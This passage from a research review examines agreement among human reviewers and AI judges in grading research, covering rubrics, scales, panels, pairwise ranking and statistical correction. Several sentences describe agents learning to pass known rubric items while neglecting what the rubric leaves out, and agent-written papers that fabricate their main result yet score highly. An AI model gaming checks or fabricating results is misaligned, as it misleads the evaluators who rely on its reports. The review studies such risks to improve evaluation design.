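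Researchers could partly test how well a judge assesses originality by rewording a published result, presenting it as new and seeing whether the judge finds the original. This would show whether the judge can recognise old work, but not whether it can assess the value of a new result.

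## Rubrics, training and review procedures that raise agreement

Two reviewers can give the same work different scores because they hold different opinions of it, or because they express the same opinion with different numbers. Training and clearer rubrics can help reviewers use the scale in the same way, but are less likely to settle a real difference of opinion.

### Training human reviewers

Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested whether an 11-minute video helps reviewers use the NIH's nine-point scale. The video explained what each score means and gave practice examples with answers, and a randomly chosen subset of 75 public health professors watched it. All the professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions of proposals, such as one that is strong but has numerous minor weaknesses. The descriptions came almost word for word from the NIH's scoring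 guide, so each had a correct score (4 in this example).

Professors who saw the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who did not. The reliability of a single rater (R1) was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Experienced reviewers, who had served on 19 panels on average, knew the scale no better than novices did. The reliability estimates are imprecise because they are based on only four descriptions, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.71 to 0.99 with the video, 0.32 to 0.96 without).

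The professors all worked from the same summary of a proposal's strengths and weaknesses rather than reviewing a proposal themselves. Real reviewers have to identify those strengths and weaknesses on their own, and often disagree about them. The shared summary is probably why even the untrained group was about twice as reliable as reviewers in the archives. The professors also couldn't look up the scale while scoring, so the test partly measured how well they remembered a video they had just watched. It shows that many reviewers don't know what the numbers mean and can learn quickly, but not how much this would improve agreement on whole proposals.

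Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, ran a randomised trial with real proposals at Norway's Foundation Dam. They assigned 19 reviewers to individual feedback and 23 to general feedback. The individual reports compared a reviewer's average and range of scores with the whole committee's, and a second report arrived while reviewers could still change their scores. The general report gave only the number of proposals and the committee's overall distribution of scores.

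The analysis covered 2,398 pairs of reviews, each by two members of the same group. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers fell from 2.2 points in 2017 to 1.9 in 2018 with individual feedback, and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. In the researchers' model, the gap fell by 0.17 points more with individual feedback than with general feedback (95% confidence interval from 0.05 points less to 0.42 points more). The added benefit of individual feedback may therefore be nothing, or as much as a fifth of the 2017 gap.

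Across all the proposals in the programme, the reliability of three reviewers' average score rose from 0.33 to 0.43 between the two years. Every reviewer in the trial received some kind of feedback, so the trial cannot show whether the reports caused the rise. The general group did better in one respect. Its agreement on whether proposals were eligible for funding rose from 86% to 93%, while the other group's barely changed. The researchers could not explain this difference and suspected an artefact.

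Reviewers mainly learn from individual feedback whether they are harsher or more lenient than their colleagues. In the later study of Norwegian funders, which included Foundation Dam, stable differences in severity explained very little of the disagreement, so correcting them could not have helped much. Other procedures have not clearly done better. In the same archives, in-depth reviews had only 6% less disagreement. In the experiments with staged NIH panels, discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels.

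Reviewers can also agree about every aspect of a proposal and still give it different overall scores if they weight the criteria differently. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, interviewed reviewers of French hospital research. The reviewers all found the funder's criteria useful, but 12 of 34 considered originality the most important, 10 chose methodology and 4 chose feasibility, while some weighted every criterion equally. Suppose two reviewers both rate a proposal 5 out of 5 for originality and 2 for methodology. If one gives originality twice the weight of methodology and the other does the reverse, their overall scores are 4 and 3.

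Abdoul and colleagues recommend a common definition of each criterion, though they did not test whether this helps. A formula with fixed weights would remove disagreement about weighting, but only because whoever writes the formula chooses the weights for everyone. The formula in AIPR, the paper-scoring system that Georgantas tested on ICLR submissions, gives novelty twice the weight of rigour, though someone who cares most about rigour might reasonably want the opposite.

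### A long rubric against a short prompt

An AI judge's prompt serves as its training in how to use a scale. Georgantas compared AIPR, which has a rubric of about 2,200 words, with a prompt of about 50 words that requested only a score from 0 to 100 and a brief reason. Both used GPT-5.4 to grade the same 100 papers.

The rubric version gave much steadier scores. On ten papers that both versions graded repeatedly, the typical standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points for AIPR and 2.8 for the short prompt. AIPR also separated accepted from rejected papers somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.87 versus 0.80. But the confidence interval for this difference ran from −0.01 to 0.16, and Georgantas had specified in advance that it must exclude zero. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.10 or more, so it doesn't establish whether the rubric made the judge more accurate.

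The rubric may not fully explain the steadier scores. AIPR's overall score is a weighted average of five separate scores, and averaging reduces noise by itself. If the errors in the five scores were independent and each as large as the short prompt's, averaging them with AIPR's weights would cut the spread from 2.8 points to about 1.5. AIPR's scores are also bunched together, which leaves them less room to vary. The short prompt's scores seem to be less bunched, since the cutoff of 60 hardly worked for AIPR but gave the short prompt a balanced accuracy of 72%.

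Even a real gain in steadiness may do little for validity. Suppose that the short prompt's scores would have a standard deviation of 6 points between papers if there were no run-to-run noise. The noise adds a variance of 2.8², or 7.8, to a variance of 36. Removing it completely would multiply the judge's correlation with the papers' true quality by

√((36 + 7.8) / 36) = 1.10

A correlation of 0.50 would therefore rise only to 0.55. Errors that the judge makes in every run, such as overrating polished prose, would remain. A rubric could even make a judge more consistent and less accurate, by directing it to features that are easy to recognise but matter little.

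Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that clearer rubric wording can make AI judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. They had Claude Opus 5.5, one of five AI judges, rewrite the rubric clauses on which the five disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the same number of less contested clauses left it at 0.57, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not change detectably (a difference of −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, the rewriting had no significant effect on either measure. None of these tasks involved grading research, but the same risk applies there, because judges can settle on a shared reading of a vague criterion that differs from the experts'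 reading.

### Rubric detail, scale length and wording

Several recent experiments varied the rubric. Most used AI-written reports that gather and explain existing knowledge on a question. These reports resemble research papers more than news summaries do, but they contain no new experiments.

More detailed rubrics do not reliably help. At LG AI Research, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, had five AI judges score 45 reports with increasingly detailed instructions, and compared the scores with those of experts on each topic:

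| Judge's instructions | Correlation with experts | Agreement among the judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality only | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions added | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 101 detailed rubric items added | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance on the topic added | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The 101 items were the same for every report, while the guidance was an expert's list of what an adequate report on each topic would have to contain. The expert's knowledge seems to have helped the judges more than a longer checklist. The evidence is limited, because a correlation of 0.64 across 45 reports has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.79. The differences between the first three rows could easily be due to chance, and so could part of the final rise.

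Shorter scales seem to raise agreement, partly because fewer possible grades leave fewer ways to disagree. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 rubric items for 101 questions, then compared expert and AI grades of the answers. The AI judges' average F1 score was between 0.53 and 0.57 when an item could be satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when it could only pass or fail. *DRBench Pro* (2026) found a similar improvement with three judges, who scored between 0.63 and 0.81 on the longer scale and between 0.84 and 0.89 on the shorter one.

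In both studies, the researchers obtained the pass-or-fail grades by merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied". Agreement rose because disagreements between those two grades no longer counted and because guessing scores higher when there are only two answers, not because the judges graded more accurately. Merging the grades makes sense if the middle one is mostly noise, but it treats a nearly complete analysis the same as a missing one.

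In *ResearchRubrics*, adding short examples to rubric items, such as the name of a study that would count as evidence, raised the judge's F1 score by one to four points out of 100. Having a language model expand and rephrase the items lowered it by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rephrasing changed the items' meaning or emphasis. If so, the judge was applying slightly different criteria from the experts.

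A rubric change that raises one AI judge's agreement with humans may not do so for another. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested rubrics for grading student essays and how well models follow instructions. Examples and added context generally increased agreement with humans, and complicated criteria reduced it. But on one of the essay tasks, adding examples and context improved GPT-4o's agreement on all five criteria and Llama 3.1's on none. A research group that changes its AI judge would therefore need to retest its rubric.

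The method of combining item grades into a total also affects agreement with experts. In *DRBench Pro*, three experts rated 72 reports. The share of rubric items that a report passed had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' ratings of overall quality. A score that rewarded both breadth across a topic and depth on individual parts reached 0.83. Two reports can pass the same number of items even if one investigates connected questions and the other collects scattered facts.

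### The kind of question

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, compared people and AI judges on several questions about the same pieces of research. They gave agents the small research task of working out what individual parts of simple language models do. For each part, the agents formed a hypothesis, planned an experiment to test it and described the part's role. The researchers knew what each part did because these language models imitate known programs.

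Two people and two AI judges graded the results on scales with written definitions, or anchors, for each grade. Khan and colleagues counted the lower of the two people's grades and the lower of the two AI judges' grades:

| Question | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between AI judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent correctly identify the model's overall task? | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Is the description of the part correct? | 0.80 | 0.75 |
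| Is the planned experiment sound? | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The AI judges agreed with people much less about the experiments than about the descriptions, but people also agreed with each other much less about the experiments. Competent graders may differ on this question, so a low kappa does not show that the AI judges were bad at it.

The anchors were as explicit for experiments as for descriptions. A plan was sound if it directly tested the hypothesis's main prediction, partially sound if it was relevant but indirect or incomplete, and unsound if it did not test the hypothesis. In one case, an agent claimed that a part computes the running share of the letter x in a sequence by reading information from earlier positions, and planned to disable the part and measure the damage. This would show that the part matters but not how it does the calculation, so the plan was graded partially sound. Another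 grader might reasonably give more weight to what the experiment would show, or to what it would leave open. For descriptions, graders could simply compare the agent's answer with the known one.

### Turning a broad question into a rubric

Suppose an agent's paper claims that a new training method makes language models better at planning. If two graders have to decide whether the evaluation is sound, one may concentrate on statistical noise and the other on whether the rival method had a fair chance. Four narrower items would make them check the same things:

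| Item | Pass | Fail | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test data are separate | No test question appears in the data used for training or for choosing settings | At least one test question appears there | Data files and a search for duplicates |
| The comparison is fair | The rival method has the same data and at least as many tuning runs | It has less data or fewer tuning runs | Settings files and logs for both methods |
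| The gain is larger than chance | There are at least five runs per method, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is above zero | There are fewer runs, or the interval includes zero | The output file from every run |
| The results are complete | The main table matches the logs and includes every finished run | A number differs or a finished run is missing | Logs of all runs |

A grader who cannot find the evidence records "cannot tell", so that a missing file is not mistaken for a proven fault. The grader also names the file that supports each verdict, so that someone else can check the grade quickly.

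The anchors need to specify how much is enough, because graders differ on partial success. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with experts on AI-written research plans. When the experts decided a plan had failed an item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but the judges were stricter overall. According to the study, this was probably because the judges and experts interpreted partial fulfilment differently. In the table above, "at least five runs" leaves less room for such differences than "enough runs" would.

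But the planning paper could pass all four items and still be unsound. Suppose its test consists of puzzles that share a few standard solutions. A model could learn these by heart and score well without planning, so the gain would be real but would not support the paper's claim. A fifth item on whether the test measures planning would cover this problem, but graders would again have to rely on their own judgement and could disagree.

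Good work can also fail these items. A study with the budget for only one very large training run per method would fail the third item, even if the gain was far too large to be chance. Five runs and equal tuning are useful conventions, but a study can be sound without them. Agents that know the items in advance can also learn to pass all of them while neglecting everything the rubric leaves out.

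### Agreement and coverage

Grades on narrow items can be highly repeatable. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, a judge graded 510 narrow, self-contained items five times each and gave the same grade every time on 99.2% of them. But agreement is higher on narrow items partly because they leave out the questions people disagree on, some of which may be the most important.

A simple calculation shows when this is a bad bargain. Suppose that checkable features account for 25% of the variance in the true merit of papers, and that contested matters such as originality, which are unrelated to those features, account for the rest. A narrow rubric measures only the checkable features, with a reliability of 0.9. A single expert scores merit as a whole, with a reliability of only 0.3:

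narrow rubric's correlation with merit = √(0.25 × 0.9) = 0.47

single expert's correlation with merit = √0.3 = 0.55

The expert's scores are more valid than the rubric's, although far less reliable. The average of three such experts would correlate with merit at 0.75, while even a perfectly reliable rubric could not exceed 0.50. The narrow rubric is more valid than the single expert only if checkable features account for more than a third of the variance in merit. No one knows the real share, and it probably differs between fields. It should be large when most papers contain basic errors, as recent agent-written ones do, and smaller when most are competent.

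Some evaluations deliberately give up coverage to raise agreement. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which grades AI-written financial reports, keeps only the rubric items on which all three AI judges agree, giving a smaller but less noisy set. The judges agreed with financial analysts slightly better than the analysts agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.62), which supports trusting the verdicts on the remaining items. The discarded items may still be important, because judges seem more likely to disagree about whether an analyst's reasoning is convincing than about whether a figure is present.

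Khan and colleagues faced the same choice and left the soundness of the agents' experiments out of their benchmark's official measures because graders agreed too little about it. The official scores therefore do not directly measure whether an agent can design a good test, an essential research skill. But they also published human ratings of the plans for a sample of tasks, so readers can still compare the agents.

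Having an expert write the criteria before seeing any of the work can limit what a rubric leaves out. The criteria are then more likely to reflect what matters for the question than what is easy for an AI judge to grade. Sharma and colleagues had people write every rubric item from scratch, because someone who only checks a machine-written list may not notice what is missing. Lee and colleagues also started from conditions that scientists had set in advance, yet agreement fell when those scientists judged quality and impact.

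Experts cannot foresee every fault, and *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that evaluators add, split and revise criteria as they see more work. Rubric writers can therefore add an item whenever an expert makes a valid criticism that the rubric does not cover. They would then need to regrade earlier submissions, because scores from different versions are not comparable. They should also test each new item on fresh work, since it will almost certainly catch the fault it was written to catch.

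Some criticisms cannot be turned into checkable items, so an evaluation also needs a separate expert judgement of merit. If merit is simply added to a rubric of 40 equally weighted items, it determines only about 2% of the total, and a paper with a pointless question can still get an excellent score. Reporting the rubric score and the merit judgement separately avoids this and lets readers see how much the experts disagreed about merit.

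## Ways of combining grades

Most evaluations collect several grades for each work, from a panel of reviewers, several AI judges or the items of a rubric. Combining the grades cancels errors that differ between grades but keeps the errors they share.

### Averaging and calibrating human scores

Averaging works slowly even when reviewers are independent. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, calculated how many reviewers the NIH would need, using the standard formula for the precision of an average:

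number of reviewers = (1.96 × standard deviation / margin of error)²

Kaplan and colleagues assumed that scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of 1 point on the NIH's five-point scale, a figure they took from students who rated proposals for short films. With that spread, the average of four reviewers' scores has a margin of error of about one point. A margin of 0.1, the smallest step on the scale at the time, would take 384 reviewers. Telling two proposals apart takes twice as many reviewers for each, because both averages are uncertain. In the film experiment, five proposals finished within 0.18 points of one another, and their order kept changing as the researchers added reviewers, up to 40 in all.

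Some of the error comes from reviewers who are harsh or lenient with everything, and calibration can remove part of it. The organisers of NeurIPS have calibrated scores since at least 2005. For the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence used the three-part model from which they later estimated how much of a score is opinion:

score = paper's quality + reviewer's offset (severity or leniency) + noise (including personal opinion)

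A program estimates all the qualities and offsets together, which is possible because each reviewer shares papers with several others.

Suppose reviewer A gives paper X a 6 and reviewer B gives paper Y a 7. If A scores everything one point too low and B scores everything one point too high, the corrected scores are 7 and 6, and X is the better paper. But most reviewers in 2014 had only about four papers, so A may have disliked those four more than other people did. With the variances Cortes and Lawrence estimated, and two other reviewers per paper, the best estimate of a reviewer's offset is about 35% of the observed gap between that reviewer's scores and the others'. If A and B each seem to be off by one point, the model changes their scores to about 6.4 and 6.6, and Y stays ahead.

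Even perfect calibration would have helped only a little. In this model, removing all the offsets would raise the reliability of one reviewer (R1) from 0.46 to 0.50, and that of a three-reviewer average from 0.72 to 0.75. Adding a fourth reviewer without calibration would raise the average's reliability to 0.77. The model also assumes that a reviewer is equally harsh with every paper at all times, but reviews that arrived after the deadline in 2014 had higher scores on average.

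Calibration works better for AI judges than for human reviewers, because one AI judge can grade hundreds of papers, which lets researchers measure its leniency almost exactly. If every judge on a panel grades every paper, differences in leniency do not affect the panel's ranking.

### Why panels of AI judges gain less

If k equally accurate judges make errors that correlate at c, averaging them reduces error only as much as a smaller number of independent judges would:

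effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven developers. The models answered questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the models' errors correlated at 0.39. Nine judges were therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

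The majority vote was right on 72.0% of these questions, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and on two further sets of questions the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Panels can still be useful, because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best, and the majority on the main set beat the average judge, which was right on 67.5%. Other ways of combining the votes, such as weighting the judges by their accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. Human annotators' errors were much less alike than the judges' errors, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8.

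*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges with openly available weights provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors, so choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee independence.

Neither study used research papers, but the 60 ICLR papers that Baumann and colleagues gave to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 allow a rough estimate. Let a be the correlation between an AI judge and one human reviewer, and b the correlation between two AI judges. If all the judges are alike in these respects, then:

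panel's correlation with one reviewer = a × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × b))

As the panel grows, this approaches a / √b. For the 60 papers, a was 0.147 and b was 0.49, so an unlimited panel would reach only 0.147 / √0.49, or 0.21. Two human reviewers of the same papers correlated at 0.137, so a perfect judge could reach at most about 0.37. The AI judges' limit is lower because much of their agreement comes from something that does not affect the reviewers' grades.

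The figure of 0.21 is probably too low, however, because the difference in leniency between the two models lowers the mixed correlation of 0.147. Taking the mean of the models' separate correlations with reviewers (0.26 and 0.12) raises the limit to 0.27. The next table shows how the correlation with one further reviewer would grow with the size of the panel:

| Graders in the panel | AI judges, mixed scores | AI judges, separate correlations | Human reviewers |
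|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

On the more favourable figures, five AI judges would predict a further reviewer's score about as well as five people would. Adding people beyond five would keep improving the prediction, but adding AI judges would make almost no difference. A panel can also do worse than its best member. Averaging the two models with equal weight would give a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.26 for GPT-5.1 alone.

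These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 60 papers, and the true limit could be close to the ceiling. They also hold only if any further judges resemble these two. A more accurate judge, or one that makes different mistakes, would raise the limit. Finally, the estimates measure only agreement with reviewers, who may miss real flaws that the models find.

### Gains from grading several times

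Asking one model for several reviews can remove only the variation between its runs. Yamada and colleagues tested how much this helped their Automated Reviewer:

| Reviews merged | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers wrongly accepted | Accepted papers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 ± 0.10 | 45% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 43% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 42% | 9% |

They chose five reviews because this version improved on the single review by every measure. But the margins of error overlap widely, and there is no reason why merging three reviews should do worse than using one while merging five does better. In the main test, on 1,000 papers, the five-review version had a balanced accuracy of 0.69. The 0.77 was therefore probably a lucky result, as often happens when people pick the best of many variants on a small sample. *The AI Scientist* (2024) tested an earlier version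 of the system on 500 ICLR papers and found that merging five reviews did not improve accuracy, although merging can make the verdict vary less between runs.

Combining different models on narrow questions has brought a small gain. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether agents can find and fix the flaws in proposed designs for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. Its rubric items come from the problems that each project's own experts raised. Three models from different companies grade every item three times, and the middle of the nine verdicts counts. To check the panel, two people independently graded 852 items:

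| Compared graders | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| One AI verdict and person 1 | 91.3% | 0.77 |
| One AI verdict and person 2 | 88.5% | 0.72 |
| Majority of nine and person 1 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Majority of nine and person 2 | 89.7% | 0.74 |

A single verdict had an average kappa of 0.74 with the two people. Taking the majority verdict raised kappa by 0.03 with one person, to 0.80, and by 0.02 with the other, to 0.74. This took nine times as much grading and improved agreement by about one percentage point. The items concern software specifications, and grading them mostly means checking whether a stated point is present, so the result may not carry over to judging the quality of a research paper.

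Voting did not help more because a majority vote can't correct a tendency that most of the voters share, and most of the panel's judges tended to be stricter than the two people. The panel marked 22.4% of the items as satisfied, whereas the people marked 27.7% and 32.3%. On the 763 items where the people agreed, the panel differed from them 32 times, and every time it withheld credit that they had given.

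### Turning rubric items into a verdict

A rubric produces a grade for each item, and an evaluation needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is a weighted average, which PaperBench uses. An evaluation can also require a work to pass a set share of the items, such as 80%, or all of them. Lee and colleagues count a submission as valid only if it passes every item.

The strictest rule is the most sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted items and the judge grades each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 grades are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A flawless paper would therefore fail about two times out of three. The table compares the rules for papers of different quality:

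| Items the paper really satisfies | Average score it would receive | Chance of passing all 20 | Chance of passing at least 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 99.7% |
| 19 | 91% | 2% | 99% |
| 16 | 77% | almost 0% | 51% |
| 15 | 73% | almost 0% | 11% |

Under the all-items rule, the judge would have to grade each item correctly 99.7% of the time to give a flawless paper the right verdict 95% of the time. Taking the majority of three gradings would raise the chance of grading every item correctly from 36% to 86%, but only if the judge's mistakes were independent from one grading to the next. If the judge repeated its mistakes, the improvement would be much smaller. However, errors that cluster in a few papers do less harm than independent errors, because more of the other papers then have every item graded correctly.

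The rule mostly errs by failing good work, which matters when an evaluation reports that no agent succeeded. Judges that tend to withhold credit, as those in *SLR-Eval* did, would make such errors more common. A flawless paper is much more likely to pass under a threshold, but papers close to the threshold still pass or fail largely by chance. An average has no cutoff and loses less information, so it is usually better for comparing agents.

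Averages have a different fault, in that good grades on most items can hide a fatal problem. A paper that satisfies 19 items and fabricates its main result would score about 91%. One solution is to require a pass on a few items where strengths elsewhere can't make up for a failure, such as honest reporting, and to average the rest. Evaluators can then use repeated grading or expert review for the required items.

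The exact weights may have little effect on how agents rank. In SLR-Eval, three models rated the importance of each rubric item and group of items from 1 to 3, and all three agreed only 48% of the time. Yet weighting them all equally hardly changed the ranking of the 23 agents (a rank correlation of 0.993). Using the mean of the nine verdicts instead of the median changed it even less. Part of the reason is that the agents' scores were spread widely, from 0.04 to 0.45. Weights could still easily decide the order of two agents with similar scores but different strengths.

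The NeurIPS review form asked for one number to cover quality, clarity, originality and significance. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that some of the disagreement between reviewers arose because each weighted these qualities in their own way. They suggest that reviewers score such qualities separately and that the committee agree on how to combine the scores.

### Ranking works by comparing pairs

When judges choose the better of two works, one that is lenient with everything makes the same choices as a strict one, so offsets don't matter. To turn the choices into a ranking, a common model gives each work a strength and assumes that:

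chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the results. If paper A beats paper B in three comparisons out of four, A's strength is three times B's. If B beats paper C equally often, A's strength is nine times C's, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Judges can therefore skip many of the 4,950 pairs that 100 papers form. The model assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If judges prefer A to B for its rigour, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its originality, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices.

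Some evidence suggests that AI judges agree with experts more often when they choose between two pieces of work than when they score each one separately. In the study by Bao and colleagues, AI judges that directly compared two hypotheses matched the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time, while one judge's separate novelty ratings matched it 43% of the time. Much of the gap may come from ties between the separate ratings. If so, comparing pairs reveals small differences that a coarse scale hides, but does not make the judge any better at recognising novelty.

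Scores can also be a good way to rank responses when a rubric spreads the scores out. The SLR-Eval check included two agents' responses to each of 14 tasks. The panel's rubric scores ranked the two responses in the same order as one person's scores did on 12 tasks, and as the other person's did on 11. With so few tasks, the true agreement rates could be as low as 57% and 49%. Nine of the 14 comparisons were also easy because they included Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored less than half as high as either of the other two agents on the full benchmark.

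Extra votes can make a ranking look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives an example in which ten judges compare the same 100 pairs of chatbot responses, producing 1,000 votes. Treating the votes as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes on the same pairs. Treating each pair as one observation avoids this, but it does not remove a bias that affects most pairs, such as a preference for polished prose. More comparisons by the same judges would only measure that preference more precisely.

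### Correcting AI grades with a few expert grades

Instead of trying to build an unbiased judge, evaluators can measure its bias and subtract it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) takes this approach to search results, using a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. An AI judge grades a large set of works, and experts grade a small random sample that the judge also grades. The version for AI judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is:

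corrected average = average AI grade on the large set − average of (AI grade − expert grade) on the small set

Suppose an AI judge reads 1,000 agent-written papers and accepts 60% of them. Experts read another 100 papers, drawn at random from the same source, and accept 32. The judge accepts 62 of those 100, so its acceptance rate is 30 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate for the 1,000 papers is 60% − 30% = 30%.

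The estimate has two sources of error, which come from the limited size of each set:

variance = variance of the AI grades / size of the large set + variance of the differences / size of the small set

Suppose that, of the 100 papers, the judge alone accepted 36 and the experts alone accepted 6. The variance of the differences is then 0.42 − 0.30², or 0.33, and the standard error of the corrected rate is

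√(0.24 / 1,000 + 0.33 / 100) = 0.06

The 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 42%. The experts' 100 verdicts alone would give an estimate of 32%, with an interval from 23% to 41%. The correction removed the judge's bias, but using only the experts' verdicts would have given a slightly narrower interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that adding AI grades to human grades improves the estimate only if the judge is accurate enough.

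A refinement called PPI++ gives the AI grades less weight when they predict the experts' grades poorly. With a very large number of AI grades, it reduces the number of expert grades needed for a given precision by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between AI and expert grades. In the example, that correlation is 0.27, so the reduction is about 7%.

Noisy expert grades limit this saving even if the judge is perfect. At ICLR, where R1 is 0.18, a judge's correlation with one reviewer can be at most 0.42. The largest possible saving is the square of that, or 18%, so evaluators who would otherwise need 100 reviews would still need at least 82. The experts' random errors do not bias the corrected average, because they cancel out over many papers, but only more expert grades can reduce the noise they add to it. A fixed number of reviews usually gives a more precise estimate of an average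 when each expert grades different papers than when several grade the same ones. Some papers still need two reviewers so that evaluators can measure how noisy the grades are.

The method saves far more expert grading on narrow rubric items. In the SLR-Eval check, the variance of the differences between the panel's grades and each person's grades was only 37% and 43% of the variance of that person's own grades. With plenty of AI grades, the simple formula would therefore cut the number of expert grades needed by roughly 60%. This estimate is optimistic because items from the same response are not independent.

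There may be a general limit on how many expert grades an AI judge can replace. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half. SLR-Eval's judges can exceed this limit because their rubrics contain the problems that the projects' experts found, which the agents never saw. A judge that assesses the merit of open-ended research does not have this advantage.

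The correction also moves the result towards the grades of whichever experts are used. In SLR-Eval, correcting with the first person's grades would raise the panel's pass rate from 22.4% to 27.7%, and correcting with the second person's would raise it to 32.3%. The two corrected rates differ by 4.6 points, almost as much as the 5.3 points the first correction adds. If one or two experts grade the whole sample, the corrected result reflects their severity, however many works they read. Dividing the sample among many experts averages out differences in severity, but it doesn't remove errors that most of them make, such as missing fabricated data because they never open the logs.

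Evaluators also need expert grades for a representative sample of the works they want to measure. A correction based on last year's agents may be wrong for new ones if the judge is more lenient with the new agents' writing. Comparing two agents therefore requires expert grades for both. Suppose the judge overrates agent A's papers by 2 points and agent B's by 1 point. A single correction estimated from an equal mix of their papers would subtract 1.5 points from each, leaving A's score one point too high relative to B's.
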